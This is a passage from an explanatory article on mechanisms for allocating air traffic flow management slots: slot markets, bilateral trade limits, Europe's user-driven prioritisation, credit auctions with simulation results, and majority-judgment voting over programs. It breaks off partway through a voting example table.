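At the prices in the six-flight example, C1 pays €600 for the 9:20 slot and loses €500 to delay, for a total of €1,100. The 9:30 slot is €200 cheaper, but C1 would lose €1,500 to delay, for a total of €1,900. An airline never pays more per minute saved, on average, than its stated cost per minute of delay.

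The FAA keeps a good deal of influence because it sets the landing windows. If two flights are due half an hour apart and get the same window, they face the same prices, although the earlier flight will have waited half an hour longer. Vazirani suggests sliding each window back by the smallest delay among flights due at that time, and notes that the FAA could also use windows to promote or demote particular flights. An airline that distrusts the FAA's judgement could therefore still dispute the windows it sets.

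An airline also cannot use a single number to describe a flight that can wait 30 minutes at little cost but misses its connections after that. Vazirani allows airlines to submit a curve for such a flight. *An Incentive Compatible, Efficient Market for Air Traffic Flow Management* (Mehta and Vazirani, 2013) goes further and lets the airline choose the window and state a separate cost for every slot in it.

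### Why the lowest prices reward honesty

Many sets of prices can support the same schedule. Suppose the sector also has a slot at 10:00 that nobody needs, so its price is zero. The price of the 9:20 slot can then be anywhere from €600 to €1,600. The lower figure is what the flights would together save if a second slot opened at 9:20, and the upper figure is what they would together lose if the existing one disappeared.

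If the authority charges the highest equilibrium prices, C1 should understate its cost. By claiming €30 a minute instead of €100, it would still get the 9:20 slot, but the price would fall from €1,600 to €900.

At the lowest prices, C1's report has no effect on what it pays for that slot. The price comes from a chain of other flights:

- A3 has the free slot at 9:50 and would pay up to €200 to move to 9:40.
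- B2 has the 9:40 slot and would pay €200 more for 9:30.
- A2 has the 9:30 slot and would pay €200 more for 9:20.

These amounts add up to €600, which is what the three flights would save in total if C1 disappeared and they all moved up, so the price equals C1's Clarke payment. Mehta and Vazirani prove that at the lowest equilibrium prices such a chain links every slot to a free one, and that every flight therefore pays its Clarke payment. They also give a fast procedure that starts from any equilibrium prices and lowers them until all the chains are complete. Vazirani had previously claimed only informally that airlines could not game the market.

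The proof treats each flight as a separate buyer, but an airline with several flights can still gain by misreporting its delay costs. Suppose airline B claims that delaying B2 costs nothing. B2 drops to the 9:50 slot, where it pays nothing and loses €600 to delay, so its total cost is the same as before. But because B2 no longer bids for earlier slots, the price of B1's slot falls from €800 to €600, which saves airline B €200. The authority could prevent this by charging each airline only for the harm it does to other airlines. Airline B would then pay €800 for its two slots instead of €1,000, but the authority could no longer work out the bill from a single list of slot prices.

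### Starting from the slots airlines already have

Castelli, Pesenti and Ranieri (2009), in *Allocating Air Traffic Flow Management Slots*, propose a market for a single sector or airport in which nobody has to buy a slot from the authority. Each flight first receives its slot under Europe's first planned, first served rule, free of charge. It then sells that slot and buys the one it has in the cheapest schedule, both at prices from the dual. Its gain is

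(delay cost in old slot − delay cost in new slot) + (price of old slot − price of new slot)

No flight loses by trading, because it can always keep its old slot. The cheapest schedule fills the same slots as the original one, so every slot that one flight sells is bought by another, and the authority neither earns nor spends anything. The outcome is also in the core, meaning that no group of flights could all do better by trading their original slots only among themselves.

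Flights that cancel get nothing for their slots. Castelli and colleagues impose this condition to stop airlines from inventing "ghost" flights and selling their slots. But the condition also removes the reward that compression gives an airline for releasing a slot, so the airline has less reason to announce a cancellation early.

### Finding the prices without asking for costs

Airlines regard their delay costs as commercial secrets, so Castelli and colleagues offer two ways to run the market without collecting them.

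In the price-adjustment version, the authority announces a price for every slot and each flight replies with the slot it wants. The authority raises the price of any slot that several flights want, lowers the price of any that no flight wants, and asks again. It stops when no two flights want the same slot. If that has not happened after a set number of rounds, all flights keep their original slots. Mehta and Vazirani object that the process is not guaranteed to settle in time.

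The other version is an auction devised by the computer scientist Dimitri Bertsekas. A flight without a slot picks the one that suits it best at current prices and raises that slot's price by the amount it would lose by taking its second choice. If all slots were free, C1 would bid €1,000 for 9:20, because 9:30 would cost it €1,000 more in delay. Any flight that held the slot must bid again, and the auction ends when every flight has a slot. Airlines have more influence over prices in this version, but they must work out their bids.

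Castelli and colleagues simulated both versions on two real regulations from August 2008, drawing each flight's cost at random between €5 and €20 a minute:

| | French sector | London City airport |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 18 | 24 |
| Capacity per hour | 14 | 18 |
| Total delay before trading, minutes | 91 | 73 |
| Total delay after trading, minutes | 93 | 77 |
| Delay cost before trading | €1,175 | €957 |
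| Delay cost after trading | €736 | €631 |
| Rounds of price adjustment | 25 | 39 |
| Rounds of the auction | 69 | 38 |

Trading cut the cost of delay by about a third in both cases. Total delay rose slightly because slots are three or four minutes wide, and a flight due partway through a slot cannot use its beginning.

Price adjustment and the auction reach the same schedule, but they can divide the gains quite differently. One flight in the French sector moved back 25 minutes and lost €225, because each minute of delay cost it €9. It received €246 under price adjustment and €310 under the auction. The flight that took its slot saved €152 and paid €59 under price adjustment and €108 under the auction. Airlines that agree to trade could therefore still disagree about which procedure to use.

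### Flights that need several slots

The 2009 market assumes that each flight crosses only one regulation. *A market mechanism for multiple air traffic resources* (Brugnara, Castelli and Pesenti, 2023) reports that 47% of regulated flights in Europe faced more than one in the first week of July 2019. It extends the market by giving each flight a bundle of time windows, one for each regulation on its route, spaced to match its flying time. The price of a bundle is the sum of its windows' prices. As before, each flight gets its original bundle for free and pays or receives only the difference in price if it switches to another.

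Two properties of the simpler market no longer hold. First, the cheapest schedule may use a window that was empty before. The flight that takes this window pays the authority, which can end up with a small surplus. Second, and more seriously, there may be no prices at which all the flights can get their preferred bundles of windows, because a window in one sector is useless to a flight without a matching window in the next.

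Brugnara and colleagues deal with this by taking a few flights out of the market. In a test with five regulations and 832 flights, four windows still had one flight too many after 371 rounds. They returned one flight from each window to its original bundle and ran the market again. The final cost was €4,191, down from €24,364 originally and €21 above the theoretical minimum.

Their other tests used real traffic from 4 July 2019 and cost estimates for each type of aircraft. For two sectors near Marseille with 64 flights between them, trading cut the cost from €1,160 to €620 and added one minute to the total delay of 105 minutes. Most of the flights traded, but 24 kept their windows. The authority's surplus of €7.26 came from one flight that bought an empty window. Giving it the window free would have been unfair to other flights that might also have wanted it for nothing.

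Savings across the tests ranged from 47% to 89%. These figures probably overstate what the market itself adds, because the baseline is an allocation in which airlines have not yet rearranged their own flights. The simulated airlines also replied instantly and honestly, often for a hundred rounds or more. Real airlines would need software to do this.

Each reply also reveals something about the airline's costs. But in the Marseille example, Brugnara and colleagues found that the authority could not deduce any upper limit on the cost for 86% of the possible bundles.

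Mehta and Vazirani would instead handle networks by running a separate market at each airport every couple of hours, for flights that are already in the air and therefore have known arrival times. The airlines would have much better information by then, but the flights could no longer wait on the ground.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

In a market where flights own their slots, a seller may gain by exaggerating its costs. Suppose that only A2 and C1 can trade, and that C1 pays whatever A2 says the swap will cost it. If A2 honestly reports its cost of €200, it receives €200 and gains nothing. If it claims €900, the swap still goes ahead and A2 gains €700. Castelli and colleagues give a similar example, in which a standard solver always picks the price that most favours the seller.

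Exaggeration is riskier if the seller does not know where in the range the price will fall, because a claim above €1,000 would prevent a profitable trade. Competition also discourages exaggeration. In the full example, if A2 asked for too much, B1 could move back to 9:30 in its place. Brugnara and colleagues rely on arguments like these and assume that airlines report honestly, which seems more reasonable when a regulation affects many flights than when it affects only a handful.

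No choice of price removes the problem completely. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, consider a seller and a buyer of a single object, each of whom knows only its own valuation. If either might turn out to value the object more, no rule can do all of the following:

- carry out every trade that would benefit the two parties together, and no others;
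- leave neither party worse off, on average, for taking part;
- make honesty each party's best policy when the other is honest;
- manage without money from outside.

The honesty condition is weaker than strategy-proofness, so the theorem rules out strategy-proof trade as well.

The theorem applies to a swap between A2 and C1, where the object being traded is the earlier place. To get honest reports from both flights, the authority could charge C1 the €200 loss that A2 reports and pay A2 the €1,000 saving that C1 reports. Neither flight could then improve its price by lying, but the authority would have to cover the €800 difference. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* explains that each party needs a reward for revealing what it knows, and the gains from the trade are too small to pay for both rewards.

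Every design for trading slots therefore lacks some desirable property. The Mehta–Vazirani market does not preserve the airlines' ownership of their slots, so a flight like B1 can end up worse off than under schedule order. The market that starts from existing slots does not ensure that airlines report their costs honestly. A fixed price of €500 for moving up ten minutes would preserve ownership, honest reporting and a balanced budget, but it would prevent some useful trades. If moving up saved C1 €450, C1 would refuse to pay €500, even though the swap would cost A2 only €200.

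The theorem does not quantify the loss, and a market that misses a few trades could still be much cheaper than schedule order. It also covers only one object, whereas airlines with several flights may want to exchange several slots at once. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) studies the next simplest case, where two parties negotiate over two assets.

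### Whether it is fair that those who pay wait less

Vazirani argues that with a market, the FAA no longer has to decide what is fair, because "whoever pays gets smaller delays". The choice is like choosing between a comfortable seat and a cheap one. Business travellers would get to their meetings, and holidaymakers would wait a little longer and fly for less.

The comparison works only if passengers know what they are buying. Vazirani accepts this and asks airlines to make the trade-offs clear. But people buy their tickets weeks before a storm, and the airline decides whether to pay only on the day itself. A passenger on B2 may need to arrive as urgently as anyone on C1.

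Prices also measure what an airline will pay, which depends partly on how much money it and its passengers have. An airline that is short of cash may be unable to spend €600 today to avoid losing €1,000 over the following week. The schedule that is cheapest in euros therefore reflects differences in wealth as well as need.

Dixit, Shakya and colleagues (2021) argue in *Egalitarian and Congestion Aware Truthful Airport Slot Allocation Mechanism* that flights from remote towns would regularly lose to flights from large cities, because they tend to earn little and often have empty seats. They propose giving these flights extra weight, based on the town's population and level of development. In tests on data from two large Indian airports, this produced 20–30% more social utility than the existing allocation or the industry's guidelines. They designed the rule for slots that airlines hold for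 a whole season, but it could also apply to delays assigned on the day of the flight.

In the six-flight example, if A2 comes from a remote town and the authority counts its costs double, it gets the 9:10 slot instead of 9:30. It pays the harm it causes, €800, divided by its weight of 2, or €400. Without the extra weight, it would have paid the same €400 and waited 20 minutes. A2 still has no reason to lie about its costs, but its airline has a reason to lobby for a higher weight.

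Airlines are also likely to resist paying for something they now get free. Under the sale in the example, their combined bill for delays and slots rises from €2,700 to €3,900, although the delays cost less. Castelli and colleagues note that critics can portray slot auctions as a way for governments to raise revenue. The objection is weaker for air taxis and delivery drones, which have no established timetable to defend. Maheshwari, Mendoza and colleagues (2024) propose such a market for these vehicles, which would request paths through several sectors on demand.

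One reply to the airlines is that flights are compensated for moving back. If every flight starts with its slot in schedule order, no flight has to pay to keep its slot, and one that moves back receives at least the cost of the extra delay. Brugnara and colleagues treat the market as equitable for this reason. However, this accepts schedule order as a fair starting point, so an airline with more scheduled flights has more slots to sell. The compensation also goes to the airline rather than to the delayed passengers.

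The other reply is to return the sale revenue. Vazirani would use it to reduce landing fees for low-budget airlines, which might help their passengers but would not help B1 if its airline did not qualify. Dividing the €2,000 equally would give each flight €333, and B1 and A2 would still be worse off than under schedule order. Paying each flight the price of its schedule-order slot would compensate everyone, but this is the same as letting the flights own those slots and trade them. The refund would then depend on prices that airlines can influence through their reports, which could bring back the incentive to misreport. The authority could avoid this by fixing refunds in advance, for example from the previous season's revenue, but some flights would still lose on the day.

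## Using credits in place of money

Airlines would resist paying for slots they now get free. An authority could instead give each airline a stock of credits, an artificial currency that is worthless outside the system. An airline spends credits to move a flight earlier and earns them by letting a flight wait. An airline that is short of money can therefore still get priority for an urgent flight.

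Credits also let an airline with one flight a day trade a delay on one day for priority on another. Suppose two such airlines want the same slot every morning, and the one that misses it waits ten minutes. Each flight's delay costs €100 a minute on one day in five, at random, and €20 a minute otherwise. If a coin toss decides who waits, delay costs the two airlines €360 a day on average. Now suppose the airline that goes first gives the other a credit, and both save their credits for days when delay is expensive. A flight then waits at €100 a minute only when delay is expensive for both, on one day in 25, and the average cost falls to €232 a day. Each airline still waits on about half the days. An airline that claimed to be urgent every morning would soon run out of credits.

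A credit has value only because it can buy a slot later. For it to keep that value, airlines have to expect future congestion and trust the authority to keep the scheme going. If they thought the scheme would end next month, they would rush to spend their credits.

### What European airlines can already rearrange

Europe's User-Driven Prioritisation Process (UDPP) lets airlines act on their own priorities without any currency. It comes from SESAR, the European air traffic research programme. Flights first receive slots on a first planned, first served basis. Gasparin, Castelli and colleagues (2025), in *A User-Driven Prioritisation Process implementation and optimisation for ATFM hotspot resolution*, describe two things that an airline may then do:

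- It can rank its flights. The Network Manager goes down the ranking and gives each flight the earliest of the airline's own slots that it can use.
- It can protect a flight by asking for an earlier slot that it does not own. In return it gives up the closest slot it owns before that one.

In the six-flight example, suppose a delay to A3 costs €60 a minute today. A3 is due at 9:25, so it cannot use airline A's 9:20 slot, and ranking does not help. Airline A can protect A3 by asking for 9:30 and giving up 9:20:

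| Flight | Before | After | Change in delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 9:20 | 9:50 | 30 minutes more |
| C1 | 9:30 | 9:20 | 10 minutes less |
| A3 | 9:50 | 9:30 | 20 minutes less |

Airline A saves €1,200 on A3 and loses €600 on A2. Airline C saves €1,000 by luck, because C1 moves into the slot that A gave up.

Occasionally no flight can use the slot, and some flights end up later than before. This happened in 49 of the 1,000 regulations that Gasparin and colleagues simulated, and the affected flights were four minutes later on average. It did not happen when flights could land up to five minutes early. In 458 of the regulations, other flights moved up as C1 does here.

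Airlines do not have to reveal their costs, and ranking gives them no reason to lie because it affects only their own slots. Protection gives them slightly more opportunity to act strategically, so the Network Manager works out each airline's requests from its priorities instead of letting the airline name the slots it wants.

### How far deployment has got

Airlines already swap slots among their own flights. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Air traffic flow management slot swapping* (2014) estimates that there are 100 to 200 swaps a day in Europe. The European ATM Master Plan describes an enhanced version that extends swaps to airlines in the same group, allows up to three swaps, and lets an airline substitute another flight for one it cancels. The plan lists this version as achieved at the end of 2021.

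UDPP itself is less far along. *Impact of cost approximation on the efficiency of collaborative regulation resolution mechanisms* (Gurtner and Bolić, 2023) lists eight airports, Paris Charles de Gaulle and seven in Germany, that use one finished part of it. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *GIVING AIRSPACE USERS A SAY IN ARRIVALS PLANNING* lists the fuller version for arrivals as "delivered" at technology readiness level 6, which means a demonstration under realistic conditions but not yet daily use. Gasparin and colleagues counted only three live trials, each a week long, with six airlines. Exchange between competing airlines, with or without credits, remains a proposal.

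### Airlines with one or two flights in the queue

Airlines with a single flight are common, and they have nothing to rank and no slot to give up. In the simulated regulations that Gasparin and colleagues based on traffic at 25 large European airports, 83% of the airlines had three flights or fewer. These airlines bore a quarter of the delay costs and saved almost nothing under UDPP.

UDPP cut the overall cost of delay by 34%. A central planner who knew every airline's costs could have cut it by 61.5%, or by 57.9% without leaving any airline worse off. The 57.9% figure matters more because it shows that airlines could share large savings without any of them losing. Small airlines did well under that plan, but under the unrestricted one, an airline with a few flights that cost little to delay could see its costs multiply so that others could save more.

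A system that suggests swaps is one way to achieve these savings. Gasparin (2021), in *ISTOP inter airline slot trading offer provider*, proposes one that would run on top of UDPP and offer trades between two airlines with two flights each. These trades resemble the two-for-two trades at Boston and also exclude any airline with only one flight.

Credits can include that airline by linking one regulation to the next. In the flexible credits scheme that Ruiz and colleagues proposed in 2019, airlines exchange delay for credits. Gurtner and Bolić suggest instead that the Network Manager assume a standard cost curve for every flight, which an airline could spend credits to replace with a more accurate one. With a fixed budget for the week or the year, an airline could not inflate the cost of all its flights. The European project BEACON also tried auctions and credits for small users. Its slot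 auction saved money in simulations, but Gurtner and Bolić doubt that airline staff could manage the trading strategies it requires during a working day.

*Regulation Zero 2* (2026) mentions a credit market that keeps airlines' preferences private and searches for a good order by repeatedly varying schedules and selecting among them.

### What rough cost figures lose

A central exchange needs some measure of airlines' costs to compare their flights. A complete report would give the cost of every flight in every slot, but airlines regard this information as confidential, and many could not calculate it. Some have detailed models, while others go by the number of missed connections or by punctuality.

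Gurtner and Bolić tested how much a simpler report would lose. They simulated regulations at 21 European airports with a model that follows connecting passengers, turnarounds and night curfews, and treated the costs it produced as the true ones. In the simpler report, three numbers describe a flight: a steady cost per minute, a time at which the cost jumps, and the size of the jump. These are the approximate savings compared with first planned, first served:

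| | True costs | Three-number version |
|---|---|---|
| Airlines rearrange their own flights under UDPP | 45% | 35% |
| A central body minimises the total cost | 58% | 48% |

With the simpler reports, central control saves only about three percentage points more than airlines could save alone if they knew their own costs exactly. When Gurtner and Bolić left out the cost per minute and kept only the jump, the central saving fell to between a quarter and a third of what it was with true costs.

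Gurtner and Bolić then added random errors to what airlines believed about their own costs. With the largest errors, central planning based on full reports made delay 8% more expensive than first planned, first served, while the three-number version still saved 38%. They are not sure why, but suspect it was partly because the errors were as likely to be too high as too low, so fitting a simple curve could average them out. An airline that always underestimates the cost of a missed connection would not get that benefit.

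Gurtner and Bolić conclude that any exchange between airlines would probably beat UDPP by only a few percentage points. That may be too pessimistic. With true costs, the gap between UDPP and the central minimum was 13 points in their study but more than 27 in Gasparin and colleagues' study, although both assumed that airlines used UDPP as well as they could. An average over all flights also does not show how much an exchange could help an airline with one flight, which gains almost nothing from UDPP however well it knows its costs.

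### Fractions of a slot

Kim and colleagues designed an auction that combines credits with the rights airlines already have. It divides the day into blocks of time. When capacity falls, every airline's right to slots in a block shrinks in proportion:

scaled right = scheduled slots × reduced capacity / normal capacity

The result may be a fraction, but flights need whole slots. Airlines settle the difference in credits:

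payment = (slots taken − scaled right) × price of a slot

A negative payment means that the airline receives credits.

In the six-flight example, suppose the sector normally takes six flights in the half hour from 9:00 but can now take only three. A1, B1 and C1 are urgent today, and delaying any of them to the next half hour would cost its airline €3,000. Delaying any of the other three would cost €600. If every airline expects a credit to save it €100 later, it would give up to 30 credits to avoid delaying an urgent flight and up to six to avoid delaying one of the others.

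The auction starts at a price of zero and goes up one credit at a time, and at each price the airlines state how many slots they want. At six credits they still want six slots. At seven they want three, so the auction stops:

| Airline | Slots under schedule order | Scaled right | Slots taken | Credits paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | −3.5 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 3.5 |

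C1 gets through in the first half hour, which it could not do under schedule order, and A2 waits instead.

In general, an airline takes a *k*-th slot if

*v*(*k*) ≥ *J*(balance after *k* − 1 slots) − *J*(balance after *k* slots)

Here *v*(*k*) is what the slot is worth to the airline now, and *J* is its estimate of what a credit balance will be worth later. The auction requires demand not to rise as the price goes up. Demand could rise because a higher price gives sellers more credits, and an airline with plenty of credits may care less about earning more and keep its slots. Kim and colleagues prove that demand does not rise with the price if the value of an extra credit does not increase as the balance grows and does not fall too fast.

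### Worse off than under schedule order

The auction is individually rational, meaning that no airline does worse than its baseline, but the baseline is the airline's scaled right rounded down to a whole number. That is one slot for A, one for B and none for C. Airline A gets its one slot and 3.5 credits, so it receives at least its baseline. But today's rule, schedule order, would have given A a second slot worth €600 to A2, and the credits are worth only €350, so A is €250 worse off than under that rule. The auction guarantees C almost nothing, because an airline with one flight in a block has a right to less than one slot whenever capacity falls, and this always rounds down to zero.

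A flight that misses out joins the demand in the next block but has no right to a slot there. Under schedule order, it would have kept its place ahead of flights due later. If C had sold its half slot for 3.5 credits, it would have had to buy a whole slot for C1 at the next price, whatever that was. That price may well be higher in a long storm, with more flights waiting in every block.

### Printing credits does not help

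When A2 and C1 swapped slots for money, the authority needed €800 from outside to get honest reports from both. If they used credits instead, the authority could cover the shortfall by issuing new credits.

Issuing new credits reduces the purchasing power of airlines that did not trade. If airline B holds 20 of the 60 credits in circulation and the authority issues ten more to others, B's share falls from 33% to 29%, and B can buy less in later blocks. Kim and colleagues therefore require that the share of all credits held by an airline that neither makes nor receives a payment does not fall. They show that this is equivalent to banning the auction from paying out more credits than it takes in.

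With that requirement, the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem applies to credits as it does to money. No mechanism can always be efficient while also making honest reporting the best strategy, leaving nobody worse off for taking part, and protecting airlines that hold credits but do not trade. Kim and colleagues keep the last two properties in full and weaken the first two.

Their auction is Pareto efficient if all airlines bid in one group, report honestly and get exactly the number of slots they asked for at the final price. But when all airlines bid in one group, an airline can influence the price through its bids. If A claims that A2 is worth 12 credits, the price rises to 13 before demand falls to three slots. A then receives 6.5 credits for its half slot instead of 3.5, and C pays the extra three.

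To limit this, the authority can split the airlines into several groups with roughly equal rights and hold a separate auction in each. The lowest of the resulting prices then applies to everyone. A seller like A can raise that price only if its own group had the lowest one, and only as far as the next-lowest. The expected gain from any false report is at most

*M* × *q*

where *M* is the most an airline could have at stake and *q* is the largest probability that one airline's false report changes the common price.

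Using more groups may reduce *q*, but it makes each group smaller and so gives each airline more influence within its group. Splitting the airlines also prevents some trades. At the common price, airlines in groups whose own price was higher want more slots than are available. Each airline first gets the whole-number part of its scaled right, and a random order decides who gets the remaining slots, so a slot can go to a flight that hardly needs it. How many groups to use is still an open question.

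### A day at San Francisco

Kim and colleagues simulated their auction on the arrivals scheduled at San Francisco on 20 August 2026, with 591 flights by 52 airlines. The airport normally lands 52 flights an hour. In the mild disruption, the rate fell to 39 an hour between 08:00 and noon. In the severe one, no flights landed between 08:00 and 10:00, and 26 an hour landed between 10:00 and 15:00.

In the simulation, the first 15 minutes of delay cost nothing. Each further minute was charged at the airline's usual operating cost for the aircraft type, and the charge doubled once the delay also held up the aircraft's next flight. Flights more than three hours late were cancelled at a cost of $305 per passenger, the average one-way domestic fare. The simulation compared schedule order followed by compression with four ways of dividing the initial credits among airlines: equally, or in proportion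 to their flights, seats or exposure. An airline's exposure is the cost of delaying all its flights by one block.

| | Schedule order with compression | Equal | Flights | Seats | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild case: total cost, $ thousand | 72.2 | 42.5 | 27.1 | 29.8 | 25.9 |
| Severe case: total cost, $ thousand | 6,077 | 4,999 | 5,653 | 5,353 | 5,404 |
| Severe case: flights cancelled | 30 | 51 | 33 | 31 | 34 |
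| Severe case: passengers on cancelled flights | 4,000 | 6,600 | 4,100 | 2,700 | 3,300 |

In the mild case, the auction cut costs by 41% to 64%. Much of this saving probably came from keeping delays just within the first 15 minutes, which are free, since the number of flights delayed longer fell from 78 to between 23 and 43. In the severe case, the auction cut costs by only 7% to 18%, but this saved between $424,000 and $1.08 million, compared with at most $46,300 in the mild case.

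Equal budgets gave the lowest total cost in the severe case because they led to the most cancellations. A cancelled flight stops adding to the cost of delay, and the airline pays only the refund. In practice, the airline must also rebook passengers and reposition crews and aircraft. If these tasks added about $90 per passenger, the schedule based on seats would be cheaper than the one based on equal budgets. If they added about $415, equal budgets would be no better than schedule order. These thresholds are rough because airlines would bid differently if cancellations cost them more, but a hotel night and a seat on another flight would probably cost more than $90.

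The simulated airlines also knew their costs and bid honestly. Simulating a single day cannot show how credit balances build up over a season, which matters because credits get their value from future use.

### Who starts with how many credits

The four budgets treat a small airline very differently. Suppose an authority shares out 60 credits in the six-flight example. A's and B's aircraft have 180 seats each and C1 has 60. Delay costs €100 a minute for C1 and €20 for the others, as in the original table. Since C already has a right to half a slot, it can afford a price of twice its balance:

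| Basis | Airline A | Airline B | Airline C | Highest price C can afford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Flights | 30 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Seats | 33.75 | 22.5 | 3.75 | 7.5 |
| Exposure | 18 | 12 | 30 | 60 |

Equal budgets protect C but leave airline A with the fewest credits per flight. At San Francisco, the largest carrier would start with the same balance as an airline with one arrival. It would probably run out early in a severe storm, which may explain the extra cancellations. Airlines could also get more credits by registering flights under separate subsidiaries.

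Budgets based on flights are less neutral than they look. Every flight brings the same number of credits, but A can spend all 30 of its credits on its most urgent flight, while C has only ten to spend. These budgets also add to the advantage of running two small aircraft instead of one large one. Basing budgets on seats removes that advantage and gives more weight to passengers, but it leaves C with almost no credits even though its delay costs the most.

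Exposure, which gives credits to the airlines that stand to lose most, did best in the mild case. It is the easiest to manipulate if the authority relies on airlines' own figures, since an airline that doubles its stated costs gets a larger budget. Kim and colleagues avoided this by estimating costs from public data on aircraft types. An authority could do the same, but public data would miss the connecting passengers that make C1 expensive.

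The San Francisco results do not show which basis is fair, because they add up costs over all 52 airlines, and a few airlines may lose heavily even when the total is low. Seats seem a reasonable compromise for a trial, since airlines cannot easily fake them and, in the severe case, basing credits on seats left the fewest passengers on cancelled flights. A minimum balance for small airlines would fix the worst part of C's problem. Kim and colleagues leave the choice of budget rule to future work.

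### Hoarding and rare visitors

An airline may save its credits for the worst storm of the year. While it saves, fewer credits circulate and prices tend to fall, so other airlines' credits buy more. When it spends them, however, it can outbid an airline whose flight would lose more by waiting. Suppose A has built up 50 of the 60 credits and C is down to two, so C can bid at most four credits for a slot. A can push the price to five and take a second slot for 2.5 credits. C1 then waits at a cost of €3,000 so that A2 can avoid losing €600. B can still keep its slot because it has a right to a whole one.

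The damage partly corrects itself because A's payment goes to C, which now has 4.5 credits and can afford a price of nine next time. An authority could speed this up by limiting balances or letting credits expire. But an airline at the limit gains nothing by letting a flight wait, and credits that expire soon are poor compensation for a delay today.

Credits work less well for airlines that rarely use the airport. A charter airline that comes to San Francisco once a year has no later block in which to use its credits, so it will bid its whole balance on its one flight even if the flight isn't urgent. Under equal budgets, that bid may beat those of flights that a delay would hurt far more. If the charter airline loses, the credits it receives are worthless to it. The same problems arise with an airline that is about to stop serving the airport.

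More of these airlines could use their credits if the credits were valid at every airport. This would suit a carrier with one flight in each of fifty regulations a year, the kind of airline that UDPP now leaves out. But an airline could then earn credits at a quiet airport, where waiting does it little harm, and spend them at a crowded one, which would raise prices for the local operators there. A private owner who flies twice a year would still have little use for credits, and may need a fixed share of slots or a place in schedule order instead.

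## Voting and negotiating over a common plan

Slot exchange, payments and credits determine which flight gets which slot after the authority has planned a program. But airlines can also disagree about the plan itself. Suppose fog halves an airport's landing rate and could lift at eleven or at two. A short program holds few flights on the ground and uses the runway well if the fog lifts early, but flights have to circle if it doesn't. A long program avoids the circling and lets airlines rebook passengers hours ahead, but wastes slots if the fog lifts early. The airport can run only one program, so airlines with different preferences can't all get the one they want.

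In the United States, FAA traffic managers discuss such choices with the airlines in conference calls. Ball, Swaroop and colleagues (2017) write in *Service Level Expectation Setting for Air Traffic Flow Management* that these calls have no fixed structure and that the most persistent or "loudest" airlines tend to have the most influence. They propose a voting system called COuNSEL, which researchers at four US universities developed with FAA support.

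### Grading plans by their goals

In COuNSEL, a plan is a set of three performance goals, each scored between 0 and 1. Capacity measures how many flights the airport handles, predictability measures how early and reliably airlines learn what will happen, and efficiency measures how cheaply the flights operate, for example by not circling. A score of 1 is the best possible in perfect weather. In bad weather no plan can score 1 on all three goals, so the airlines consider only plans in which improving one goal would worsen another.

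Each airline grades each plan from 0 to 100, ideally in proportion to the plan's value to it. A plan's majority grade is the highest grade that more than half of the airlines matched or exceeded. This is the median if the number of airlines is odd, and the lower of the two middle grades if it is even. The plan with the highest majority grade wins. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki devised this method, which they call majority judgment.

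Suppose that airlines A, B and C have equal votes and choose between two programs. C runs a hub, and long ground delays would break its passengers' connections. Each airline starts from a grade of 100 and takes off 2.5 points for every €1,000 that a program would cost it:

| | Short program | Long program |
|---|---|---|
| Goals: capacity, predictability, efficiency | 0.95, 0.86, 0.88 | 0.88, 0.94, 0.92 |
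| Cost to A, and its grade | €16,000 (60) | €8,000 (80) |
| Cost to B, and its grade | €16,000 (60) | €8,000 (80) |
| Cost to C, and its grade | €12,000 (70) | €36,000 (10) |
| Total cost | €44,000 | €52,000 |
| Majority grade | 60 | 80 |

The long program wins, although it costs the airlines €8,000 more in total. A and B save €8,000 each, and C loses €24,000.

There are infinitely many possible sets of goals, so COuNSEL works in rounds. The airlines grade a few plans, the FAA or the airlines propose new ones that are either similar to the winner or different from it, and the airlines grade again. Ball and colleagues expect the process to take less than half an hour at first, and minutes once airlines have software to grade plans for them. Once the grading ends, traffic managers have to design a program that meets the winning goals.

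### Averages, rankings and majorities

Other ways of combining the airlines' opinions would give different results. Suppose A and B also grade a late-starting program at 40, and C grades it at 30. Under a ranking rule, a plan gets two points from each airline that ranks it first and one from each that ranks it second.

| Rule | Winner | Total cost | Could an airline gain by misreporting? |
|---|---|---|---|
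| Highest average grade | Short program | €44,000 | Yes: A grades the short program at 0 |
| Most points from rankings | Tie between short and long | – | Yes: A ranks the late program above the short one |
| One vote per airline | Long program | €52,000 | No |
| Highest majority grade | Long program | €52,000 | No |

The average grade reflects how much C would lose, so the cheaper program wins. But it also gives A a reason to exaggerate. If A grades the short program at 0, that program's average falls from 63 to 43, below the long program's 57. The majority grade protects the result from such exaggeration because only the order of the grades around the middle matters. C cannot change the result by grading the long program at 0 instead of 10. For the same reason, the result would not change if the long program cost C ten times as much.

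Airlines could also vote on allocations based on different ideas of fairness. *A decision making framework for incorporating fairness in allocating slots* (2021) examines three measures of fairness between airlines at a congested airport and then uses a stakeholder vote to select an allocation. The authority then doesn't have to choose a measure itself, but a majority may prefer the measure that suits it.

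### How a majority can shift delay onto a minority

A single bad result may not matter much to C, since it could be in the majority on another day. The problem is worse if A and B have similar timetables and want long programs every time. They then save €16,000 between them on each foggy day and cost C €24,000. Airline staff who tried COuNSEL in 2014 raised the concern that the same coalition might control every decision at certain airports.

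Giving larger airlines more votes changes who can form a majority. If C operated 60% of the affected flights and votes followed flights, C alone would decide and the short program would win. Ball, Barnhart and colleagues (2014), in *Distributed Mechanisms for Determining NAS-Wide Service Level Expectations*, consider it undesirable for one airline to hold a majority, so they tested weights that grow more slowly than the number of flights. One such formula is

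weight of an airline = (number of its affected flights)^*a*

where the authority chooses *a* so that the largest airline has, for example, 40% of the total. With C at 40%, A and B have 60% between them and the long program wins again. The cap prevents a dominant airline from dictating the plan, but here it does so by letting two smaller airlines impose higher costs on it. Weights based on the cost of delay might avoid this, but airlines would then have a reason to exaggerate their costs.

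### When a false grade pays

Majority judgment is not strategy-proof. Swaroop (2013), in *Problems and Models in Strategic Air Traffic Flow Management*, gives an example with five airlines and three plans:

| Airline | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| 3 | 10 | 60 | 60 |
| 4 | 20 | 70 | 30 |
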